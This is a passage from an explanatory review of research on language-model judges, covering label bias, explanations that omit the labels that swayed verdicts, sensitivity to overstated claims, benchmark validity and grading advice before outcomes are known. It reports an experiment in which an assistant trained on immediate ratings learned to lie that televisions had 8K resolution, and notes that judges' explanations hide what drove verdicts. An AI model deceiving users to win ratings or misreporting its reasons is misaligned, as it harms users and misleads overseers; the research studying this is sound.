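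Judges can also debate before they vote. When Yang and colleagues paired the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose 24.3 points from the first round to the end of the debate, reaching 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own. Some of the improvement may not have come from the debate, because the software recorded answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened.

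### Reading the judge's explanation

Evaluators can sometimes find biased verdicts by reading the judges' explanations, when these mention the cues that influenced the verdicts. Ye and colleagues found that the explanations from the judges they tested mentioned a preference for answers with citations. But other cues seldom appear in explanations.

Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Some labels attributed the text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Others dated it to 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored text dated 2025, and ranked experts above other humans, humans above language models, and language models above unknown sources. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels and credited the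 content instead.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels about the writer's education, age, gender and ethnicity. They gave the two texts opposite labels, then swapped the labels and measured how much each judge's choices changed. The table shows the results for the LitBench stories. A shift of 16 points means the judge chose the first story 16 points more often when it had the favored label than when the other story had it.

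| Judge | Date label, shift (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Education label, shift (points) | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

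An accurate explanation needs to mention the label only when the verdict would have been different without it. A shift of 71 points means that the label decided at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned it.

Across all labels and judges, about 10% of explanations on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench mentioned the label, while verdicts shifted by an average of 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. On ELI5, 46% of Gemma's explanations and 57% of Qwen's mentioned the date, far above the average, yet their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

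A judge's explanation can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdict. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen's explanations mentioned the writer's ethnicity, but swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. Searching explanations for suspicious words would therefore miss many biased verdicts and flag some unbiased ones.

Some of these shifts may be defensible, because a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date and the prompt did not tell the judges to ignore the labels. Preferring a story because of its date is harder to justify. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which may have kept some judges from mentioning the labels. None of the judges tested is from 2026.

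Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose having the judge write notes on each text before it states a preference. The notes follow fixed criteria and include quotations from the source document. The judge cannot then revise them, and must score and rank the texts from the notes alone. Tapwal and colleagues report that, in tests on summaries, verdicts and explanations were much less sensitive to false labels with this method than with ordinary prompting. They also compare explanations when the verdict stays the same, since a label can change the reasons a judge gives without changing its choice. Neither approach can be used with decision models, which give no reasons.

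## Does a judge without these biases measure the right thing?

Corrections such as order averaging and length control aim to stop verdicts from changing for irrelevant reasons. A judge could meet that aim perfectly and still be useless. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading on a wall and on a table, as it should, but it also gives that reading when the room freezes. Its readings are reliable (consistent) but not valid, because they don't measure temperature.

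A judge can also lack validity because researchers asked it the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a system of cooperating language-model agents. Researchers wanted to count hallucinations, meaning false statements that an agent asserts, but their judge looked for any statement that contradicted the facts. When an agent reported a teammate's error, the judge could count the report as a hallucination. The same problem appeared in labels from three capable judges, so a better model would not have solved it. The mismatch was also related to the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

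### Invariance and sensitivity

In August 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, proposed two rates that together would expose a stuck thermometer. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied self-preference.) Invariance, *S*, covers edits that should not affect the verdict, and sensitivity, *R*, covers edits that should:

*S* = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that leaves the right verdict unchanged)

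*R* = P(verdict changes, given an edit that changes the right verdict)

As with surface cues, the construct determines which rate an edit belongs to, regardless of the edit's size. Replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its claims unchanged.

Neither rate limits the other, because how a judge reacts to a new layout doesn't determine how it reacts to a new claim. A judge that always gives the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, like the thermometer. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Neither judge is useful, and averaging the two rates doesn't distinguish them, since both score 0.5.

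At least one earlier study measured judges' sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, none had. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in answers and checked whether a judge lowered its score. In one group of 528 errors, a judge with a basic prompt missed 73%, including 89% of the spelling mistakes and 91% of the changes that made an answer less comprehensive. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also tests judges with both kinds of edit. The newer study adds a direct comparison of the two rates and has people decide which edits should change the verdict.

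### Small edits to scientific claims

The property being measured in this study is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited sentences that matched their evidence, and a model from a second family checked that each edit had changed only the intended feature. Three people then read each pair without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. They labeled 478 pairs, and on average two readers agreed 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept 246 edits that made the claim too strong and 96 that left it unchanged. Seven judges from other model families then scored the sentences, which came from four domains.

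The edits that made a claim too strong did so in two ways. A scope edit widens what the claim covers, and a strength edit makes it commit harder to the same ground. To adapt one of the study's examples, suppose the evidence supports "The method may improve performance in this basin":

- Scope edit: "The method may improve performance in all basins."
- Strength edit: "The method improves performance in this basin."

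The researchers chose a cutoff for turning each judge's scores into verdicts so that *S* was at least 0.90. On average, the judges then kept 94.5% of their verdicts when an edit was irrelevant (*S* = 0.945), but changed only 31.9% when it made the claim too strong (*R* = 0.319). Some of those changes may be accidental, since 5.5% of verdicts changed after an irrelevant edit.

| Judge | Invariance (*S*) | Sensitivity (*R*) | *R*, scope edits | *R*, strength edits |
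|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest invariance, so a test of irrelevant edits alone would put it at the top, but it missed more than 90% of the edits that mattered.

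All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.052 to 0.189. The size of the edits doesn't explain the gap, since both kinds changed sentence length by about 5%.

The judges responded most often when an edit strengthened a quantifier or extended the claim to another domain (44.5% each). They responded least often when it removed a hedge (21.0%) or added an intensifier such as "substantially" (23.5%). Chen and colleagues had expected judges to miss strength edits because deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no sign of the deletion. That can't be the whole explanation, because an intensifier is a visible addition and the judges usually missed it too. The rates for strength and scope edits also overlap, since judges noticed the removal of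 a condition (37.9%) more often than the widening of a population (29.9%), which is a scope edit.

### What this means for confident answers

Earlier tests of hedges did not show whether a judge detects a claim that is too strong for its evidence. These seven judges usually missed such claims, changing their verdict only about a fifth of the time when an edit removed a hedge that the evidence required.

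This matters more because some judges also penalize correct answers that hedge, as Lee and colleagues and Datta and Baitalik found. If a judge has both faults, a model trained on its verdicts is penalized for expressing doubt and risks little by overstating its case. But no single study has shown both faults in the same judge, and the tasks differ. In the earlier tests, judges assessed correctness, and a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Here the judge had to assess whether the claim matched its evidence, so it should have taken the hedge into account.

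### How far the result reaches

The high value of *S* rests only on changes of format, register and word order, so it does not show that these judges are free of the biases in earlier tests. Chen and colleagues also tried two edits that lengthen a sentence, but excluded both because annotators disagreed too often about whether they changed the claim. Some of the padding contained phrases such as "in practice", which seem empty but add a claim about how often a result holds. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, about two thirds were judged by a majority of annotators to differ from the original in what they claimed. Filtering out such phrases reduced this share to about a tenth. Other experiments with padding may have the same problem, because text that an experimenter considers redundant can still change an answer's meaning.

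*R* may be low partly because the judges scored each sentence separately, while the annotators saw both versions side by side, which makes a missing "may" much easier to spot. GPT-5 also missed many differences when it scored answers one at a time in Landesberg's study. We don't know how well people would have done if they had seen one sentence at a time.

Side-by-side comparison may not solve the problem, however. The model that checked the edits saw both versions, but when asked whether the new one was broader, it detected only 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. People had not confirmed the direction of these edits, and "broader" is an odd word for a sentence that has lost a hedge, so the second figure may be too low.

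The choice of judges is another limit, because most of the seven are small or inexpensive models and none is among the strongest of 2026. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven, picked the correct answer in 83.1% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger judge might also notice more overclaiming, but we can't tell from this study.

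It also covers only one construct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Zheng and colleagues, provides some evidence from another field. It tested a judge on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against written criteria. The researchers rewrote each response to reverse the part relevant to one criterion, so the verdict on that criterion should have changed. It changed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If some of the rewrites failed to reverse that part, the judge was right to keep its verdict in those cases, so its true sensitivity may be higher.

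The abstract of Chen and colleagues' recent preprint reports that asking a model for accuracy has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the body states that the team has not measured this. They also have not run their planned test of whether a vote among several judges raises *S* without raising *R*.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Researchers usually assess a judge's validity by its agreement with existing labels. Yang and colleagues, for example, measure "judgment validity" with accuracy and kappa. Agreement is a good measure of validity only if a judge has to assess the construct to match the labels.

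Chen and colleagues tested this on five public label sets with three deliberately crude predictors. One used only an answer's length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedges, and the third used short sequences of characters. None of them had access to the question. With both answers in a pair available, where guessing would be right half the time, these predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels:

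| Label set | Labels matched from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually and so has no comparable figure.

An attempt to control for length can introduce the opposite bias, as it did in RewardBench. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that a model could not score well by favoring length. The requirement can't have applied throughout, because the better answer is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs. But a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so the benchmark gives an advantage to a reward model that is biased against length. Fein and colleagues found this bias in newer reward models when the models judged wordy solutions to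 mathematics problems.

These results make high agreement less impressive. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out. A judge that matches people that often is 31 points above chance but only about 14 points above a predictor that has never seen the question, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of pairs. Agreement is still informative, since judges in the audit by Norman and colleagues reached 79% to 85%, but it can't show how much of a judge's success comes from surface cues.

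Labels that surface form can predict aren't necessarily wrong. The longer answers may have been better, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate this from a preference for length. Writing each answer in three styles, as in RM-Bench, may be a partial remedy. This makes style less useful for predicting which answer is better, and RM-Bench's labels were the hardest to predict from surface form.

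### The 21-judge audit

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agreement by comparing benchmarks. They tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured agreement with the labels, position bias and, for 16 of the judges, whether those judges repeated their verdicts.

The 21 judges' kappa scores varied more than four times as much on JudgeBench (0.271 to 0.875) as they did against MT-Bench's human preferences (0.376 to 0.511). Across three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench, where it was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457.

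Harder pairs also made some judges less stable. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench when the answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

The audit also found two judges that were very consistent but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a repetition reliability of 0.992 but favored one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 but favored one position in about 62%. Repetition alone is a poor test of a judge, because a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly.

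Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and attribute this gap to agreement by chance. Chance can't account for most of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, as they assume, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78:

(0.85 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

The reported kappa values are near 0.48, which would correspond to agreement of about 65%. The reported agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie. If kappa includes those pairs, most of the gap between those figures and 65% comes from ties, which judges often fail to match. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, whose GPT-4 judge also agreed with people much less often once ties were included.

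The audit ends with a minimum procedure for testing a judge. Evaluators report kappa as well as raw agreement, show each pair in both orders, repeat each test at least three times, and use at least one benchmark of preferences and one of correctness. If a judge is very consistent, they also check that its position bias is low. This procedure would expose a judge that always chooses the first answer, but it would do less to expose one that misses a deleted hedge, because it includes no small edits that should change a verdict. JudgeBench requires a judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the two answers in a pair can differ in many other ways.

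### Consistent scores and what they measure

Some reliability statistics don't describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) examined one of these, KR-20, which applies when a judge checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no items. KR-20 is high when answers that satisfy some items also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu built short science answers from known claims, so the right verdict on every item was certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them against ten-item lists.

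KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The low value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable, because a perfect judge would have scored about the same, and this one was wrong on only 4.72% of items. In simulations with that error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu makes a related criticism of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although the measured reliability also depends on how varied the answers are.

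Comparing the verdicts with the correct ones showed that Haiku was too lenient, which KR-20 could not have revealed. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer did not satisfy and rejected only 0.1% of those that it did satisfy.

A judge's ratings may also follow something that is easier to measure than the trait it is asked to rate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026), Contreras had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 2,500 answers from 25 models on five traits, including verbosity, and had 151 people rate 300 of them. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's. A long answer is not verbose if the question needs the length, so the judges may have treated length as verbosity more than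 people did.

But much of this difference could be noise in the human ratings. Their reliability for verbosity was only 0.31, so even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a measured correlation of at most about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87. The ratings also measured how verbose the answers were, so they don't show whether the judges would have preferred the longer ones.

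The main part of the study gives a clearer example of reliability without validity. Contreras had the 25 models describe their own behavior in a questionnaire. Their descriptions were highly consistent, but across the five traits they correlated on average only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the models behaved. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the correlation was 0.18 with people's ratings and 0.53 with the judges' ratings. Anyone who checked the questionnaire only against the judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well for this trait. The difference between people and judges is tentative because it rests on 25 models and a single test that only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042).

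## Can a judge's score stand in for long-term benefit?

Contreras could check the models' descriptions of themselves against people's ratings of their behavior. Nobody has such a check when a judge grades advice about a career, an illness or an investment, because the result may not appear for months or years. Developers must decide before then which answers to reward and which model to release, so they may be tempted to ask a judge which answer will benefit the user most in the long run.

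There is a simple argument against relying on the judge's verdict:

1. The weaker the direct evidence about the quality being judged, the more a verdict depends on surface cues.
2. At the time of grading, direct evidence of long-term benefit is weak.
3. Without the eventual outcomes, nobody can measure how often the judge is wrong.

If all three claims are true, judges are most easily swayed by surface cues on the task where we are least able to notice it. But the claims are not equally well supported, and the last is too strong.

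### Cues matter more when other evidence is weak

An illustration with invented numbers shows why the first claim is plausible. Suppose the true benefit of answers varies around an average of zero with a variance of 1. A judge can't observe the benefit but has two noisy indications of it. One is a direct signal, such as how well the advice fits the facts of the user's case. The other is a surface cue, such as a confident tone. Each equals the benefit plus independent, normally distributed noise. The cue's noise has a variance of 4, and the signal's noise has a variance of *v*. The best possible estimate of the benefit is then:

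estimate = (signal ÷ *v* + cue ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ *v* + 1 ÷ 4)

The table shows the weights that this formula gives to the signal and the cue.

| Noise variance of the signal (*v*) | Weight of the signal | Weight of the cue | Cue's weight relative to the signal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.05 | one sixteenth |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | equal |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.19 | four times |

The cue is equally informative in every row. It gains weight only because the direct signal has become less useful.

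Relying on the cue is rational here. In the last row, an estimate that uses both the cue and the direct signal has a correlation of 0.49 with the true benefit, compared with 0.24 for the direct signal alone. But the cue becomes less reliable when writers learn to produce it, for example because a developer trains them on the judge's scores. Suppose a confident tone varies as much as before but is no longer related to benefit. If the judge keeps its old weights, its correlation with benefit falls from 0.49 to 0.10, below the 0.24 it would get by ignoring tone. In the first row, the same change would lower the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89.

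The October 2026 rerun of CALM is a partial test with real judges. Most cues flipped 30% of the decision models' least certain verdicts but only 3% of their most certain ones. After allowing for differences between tests, models and items, Lukassen and colleagues found that each 0.1 increase in the probability a model gave its verdict roughly halved the odds of a flip. They also cite a separate study of the decision model Jev, where reversing the order of two answers flipped 46% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3 of the 1,293 verdicts at 0.9 or above.

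This pattern could arise even if the models gave a cue no more weight when they were unsure. If a cue always lowers an answer's probability by 0.08, it reverses the verdict when the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.47, but not when it falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The rerun therefore supports a weaker claim than the illustration does, namely that a cue often decides the verdict when other evidence doesn't separate the answers. Hedges also did this when they broke ties between correct answers. The weaker claim is still worrying for anyone who has to act on the verdict.

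The two exceptions were emotional tone and invented citations. When the better answer had either one, the models also reversed verdicts they had been sure of. Good direct evidence protects a judge against most, but not all, of the cues in the rerun.

Counting flipped verdicts also misses part of the effect. With some cues, including citations and a change of position, between 19% and 24% of prompts left the median decision model's verdict intact but moved its probability by over 0.10. Such shifts were roughly as common as flips. A developer who used the probability as a reward would carry these shifts into the model's training.

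An evaluator might treat a judge's low confidence as a warning that a cue could have decided the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues think this is useful for most cues, but high confidence can be unwarranted. On the preference pairs, Solar Decide's average confidence was 90%, but its verdicts matched the labels in only 67% of cases. They could detect this overconfidence because the pairs had labels. They also found that the better-calibrated decision models were no less biased.

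### Grading investment decisions before the returns

In investing, for example, the evidence available at the time of grading is weak. A sound investment may lose money for two quarters and pay off over five years, while a careless trade can make a profit by luck. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studies how judges grade the reasons for a trade when no returns are available.

Four models received 60 one-minute price readings for cryptocurrencies, the state of a portfolio and a set of limits on what they could do. Each model chose its trades and wrote a short rationale, for a total of 1,000 rationales across five market periods. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including use of information, handling of uncertainty and awareness of the portfolio's limits.

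Chang and colleagues also had the judges score 100 artificial rationales. Fifty were long, confident and wrong. The other fifty were correct, had at most 60 tokens, cited at least three features of the market and contained no hedges.

The ordinary rationales averaged 4.35 and the confident wrong ones 1.44, so the judges did not simply reward length and confidence, and they rejected bad reasoning when they could detect it. But the short correct rationales scored only 1.54, almost as low as the wrong ones. Training a model on these scores would do little to favor brief correct rationales over long incorrect ones.

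Length had almost no linear correlation with the scores of the ordinary rationales (−0.077). Chang and colleagues therefore propose a threshold of about 60 tokens, below which judges mark a rationale down heavily whatever it contains.

Their own data make it hard to believe that length alone is responsible. Gemini wrote 84.4% of its ordinary rationales in fewer than 60 tokens. If those had scored 1.54 and all its longer ones had scored a perfect 5, Gemini's average would have been about 2.1. But its actual average was within 0.03 points of those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B, which almost never wrote such short rationales. Given the overall average of 4.35, Gemini's must have been at least 4.1, so its short rationales evidently scored well.

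The artificial rationales must therefore have lacked something besides words. One of the six criteria is the handling of uncertainty, and these rationales were designed to contain no hedges. They may also have left out the size of the trade or the limits on the portfolio, which are among the other criteria. Chang and colleagues say they can't separate a dislike of the terse style from a preference for rationales that cover every item in the scoring guide. If coverage is the explanation, the judges were following their instructions. The study can't show whether a rationale that covers every item leads to better investments.

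Agreement among the judges did not expose the problem, because they shared whatever caused the low scores. Their average kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones, was 0.72, far above the 0.4 that Chang and colleagues had required in advance. Leaving out the judge from the writer's model family did not change the scores of the artificial rationales.

The judges agreed least (kappa 0.20) on whether a rationale took account of the portfolio's limits, even though one can check much of this with arithmetic. Chang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for this criterion so that a top score required explicit sums for cash, position and leverage. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales, the average score fell by 0.42 points, and Qwen3-235B replaced Claude as the best model on the criterion. Claude seems to have gained from discussing the limits at length under the vaguer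 instructions. Only one judge rescored the rationales, so we don't know whether the new wording would make the judges agree more.

ValueBlindBench, a preprint from the AI company Blossom AI, doesn't compare the judges' scores with returns. Its task uses an hour of prices, while long-term investing would involve company accounts and a horizon of years. Chang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and don't claim to measure investment skill. The study shows what judges reward when outcomes are missing, but not whether they are wrong to reward it.

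### Why early feedback rewards false reassurance

To test whether early ratings mislead, researchers have to record both the ratings and what happens later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for shopping advice in *RLHS*. They start from the premise that the benefit of advice depends on what the user does after reading it and on what follows from that choice. Anyone who rates the advice before that happens has to predict those consequences, and the advice itself can influence the prediction.

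The problem becomes clearer if we distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

- Foresight value: the benefit that the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation
- Hindsight value: the benefit that a model of the world predicts, when that model has not seen the conversation

An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. If the assistant says so, the shopper buys nothing and may leave disappointed. If it lies and says that two of them have it, the shopper buys one and leaves happy. The conversation with the lie has the higher foresight value and the lower hindsight value.

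Liang and colleagues tested whether training on early feedback produces this behavior. In their simulated shop, the assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and the user had to ask about them. The user's benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 gave 0.8.

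A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user and provided the feedback, so the assistants learned from a language-model judge. When the judge gave feedback at the end of the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training while the user's true benefit fell below zero. One trained model falsely told the user that two products had 8K resolution.

The proposed remedy is to simulate the outcome before asking for feedback. After the simulated user makes a choice, a language model generates the consequences, for example that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution. The judge then rates the whole episode. The conversation still influences what the user chooses, but it can't influence the simulated consequences of that choice, so false reassurance is no longer rewarded. In the 8K example, the model trained this way correctly told the user that none of the products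 qualified.

Liang and colleagues then tested both training methods on 200 people recruited online. Each person talked to one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the study used those choices to calculate a regret rate.

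| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Users' ratings before the outcome were practically the same for the two assistants, although one left users worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other clearly helped them. An evaluator who had only those ratings could not have told which assistant was better. Among users of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating had no detectable relation to the benefit that person received, whereas the two were related among users of the other assistant.

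Early ratings predicted benefit for the honest assistant but not for the model that had learned to please. This matters for anyone validating a judge, because an evaluator who studied only the honest assistant might have concluded that it was safe to train on those ratings.

The experiment has clear limits. It measured the outcome minutes later in the same session, nobody had to live with a real purchase, and the assistants were small models. The evidence hidden from the user also already existed in a table of features, so a judge with access to the table could have caught the lie about 8K resolution immediately. A judge scoring long-term benefit can't check the facts that would settle the matter, because they don't exist yet.

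This difference also limits how much simulated hindsight can help. In the shop, a simulator can work out the outcome from a table. To simulate whether a person will be glad in ten years that they changed careers, it would have to make the same prediction that the judge finds difficult. Liang and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that even if the simulator is wrong, its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant can't distort them to its advantage. But an assistant might still learn to steer users toward choices whose results the simulator overrates.

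### What evaluators can learn without outcomes

Evaluators can find some of a judge's errors without data on outcomes. If a verdict changes when someone swaps the order of two answers or adds an irrelevant cue, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever answer would have helped the user more. But without outcome data, evaluators can't show that the remaining verdicts are right.

The same is true of disagreement between judges. In the October 2026 preprint *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tried to choose a judge for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Expert time is scarce, so they wanted to rule out poor judges before asking experts to grade anything.

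Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios together with model feedback. The researchers kept 200 for testing, drew training sets of three sizes from the other 3,800, and fine-tuned two small language models on each set. The six resulting versions each answered the 200 test scenarios. Five judges scored the 1,200 answers on seven criteria, such as correctness, safety and whether the answer contained invented claims. Two judges were commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other three could run on the institution's own computers.

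The screening went through these checks:

- Are the scores usable, or are some missing, off the scale or all the same?
- Does a local judge agree with the commercial judges about as well as they agree with each other?
- Does a judge favor answers from its own model family?
- Would a different judge have led to a different choice of coach?

Some of the judges' failures were easy to find without an expert. One of the coaching models produced 35 answers that ran on until they reached the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave these answers an average of 0.44 for relevance, compared with 0.98 for normal answers from the same versions of the coach. Granite-4.2-30B missed the problem, giving them 0.98 compared with 0.99 for normal answers. GPT-6.1 Sol marked them down for relevance but scored them slightly higher than normal answers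 for completeness.

Other differences between the judges were harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39% of one coach's answers, while the other four judges did so in 4.5% to 20%. Across the two coaches in the main comparison, it flagged 39 answers that no other judge flagged. It may have noticed inventions the others missed or raised false alarms, and DeShong and colleagues say they can't tell which without experts.

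We can still set a minimum for the errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same verdict on invented claims for 80.5% of the answers. If each answer either contains such a claim or doesn't, one of the two judges was wrong about the other 19.5%. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half of that:

average error rate ≥ (1 − 0.805) ÷ 2 = 9.75%

Agreement between the two judges doesn't limit how many errors they could have made, because they may have made the same mistake on any number of the answers they agreed on. Judges from different model families often do make the same mistakes.

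Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of the seven criteria. The standard was modest, because the commercial judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 for correctness. The researchers also set the pass mark after seeing the results, although they report that most other pass marks would have led to the same decision.

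The judges' scores did not settle which coach was better. Average correctness scores for the same coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no judge scored the two coaches more than 0.036 apart. DeShong and colleagues chose one coach partly because it never produced runaway answers. They describe their choice as a candidate for expert review and state that a judge's similarity to other judges is not accuracy.

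No expert has graded any of the answers or checked the scenarios or the model feedback that the judges used as a reference. The planned expert review would show whether the judges recognize clinically correct feedback, but not whether students who use the coach become better at treating patients, which is the benefit the coach is supposed to provide.

### Do human experts do any better?

One objection is that the argument applies equally to human experts, who don't know next year's returns either when they read an investment rationale. Chang and colleagues make this point to explain why they did not use experts as their standard. Because experts may also disagree, reward polished memos or mark down terse but correct reasoning, Chang and colleagues propose testing a panel of experts in the same way as a panel of judges.

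The reply is right that expert approval doesn't prove long-term benefit. The experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this too, since participants' ratings before the outcome also failed to distinguish the helpful assistant from the harmful one. But those participants were shoppers, not experts. Chang and colleagues report no data on experts, so they show only that experts could fail in the same way as judges.

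Experts may judge long-term benefit somewhat better than language models do. An experienced dentist has seen what became of earlier patients and may have learned which kinds of advice work. A language model has read about such outcomes but usually isn't told how its own verdicts turned out. Experts can also notice existing faults that a model judge misses, as the examiners of the Polish legal rulings did. Experience may help little in fields where feedback is rare or noisy, such as investing.

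If an expert and a language-model judge are both too easily impressed by confidence, the expert's errors are limited to the cases they review, but the judge may grade millions of answers, and a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit the weakness. So a judge that is as good as an expert on today's answers isn't necessarily as safe to use as a reward.

### Calibrating a judge with a sample of outcomes

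Another reply is that if evaluators can observe the outcomes of a small sample of answers, they can learn how the judge's scores relate to real benefit and correct the scores of the rest. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) sets out such a method, adapted from economics, where researchers predict a slow outcome from measures that are available sooner.

The method compares systems, such as two models or two prompts, and works as follows:

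1. Each system answers the same prompts, and a cheap judge scores all the answers.
2. The evaluator obtains the expensive measurement for a small random sample of one system's answers. Landesberg and Narayan call the source of this measurement the oracle.
3. A regression learns to predict the oracle's value from the judge's score. It can also use the answer's length, which corrects for a judge that favors long answers.
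4. The evaluator applies this prediction to every answer and averages the results for each system.
5. For each new system, the evaluator obtains another small oracle sample and checks whether the predictions are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator fits the regression again or declines to report a value for that system.

The prediction in the third step must never fall as the regression's combined index of score and length rises, and its average must match the average in the sample. The final estimate also includes a correction for the errors that remain in the oracle sample:

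estimate = average prediction over all answers + average of (oracle value − prediction) over the sample

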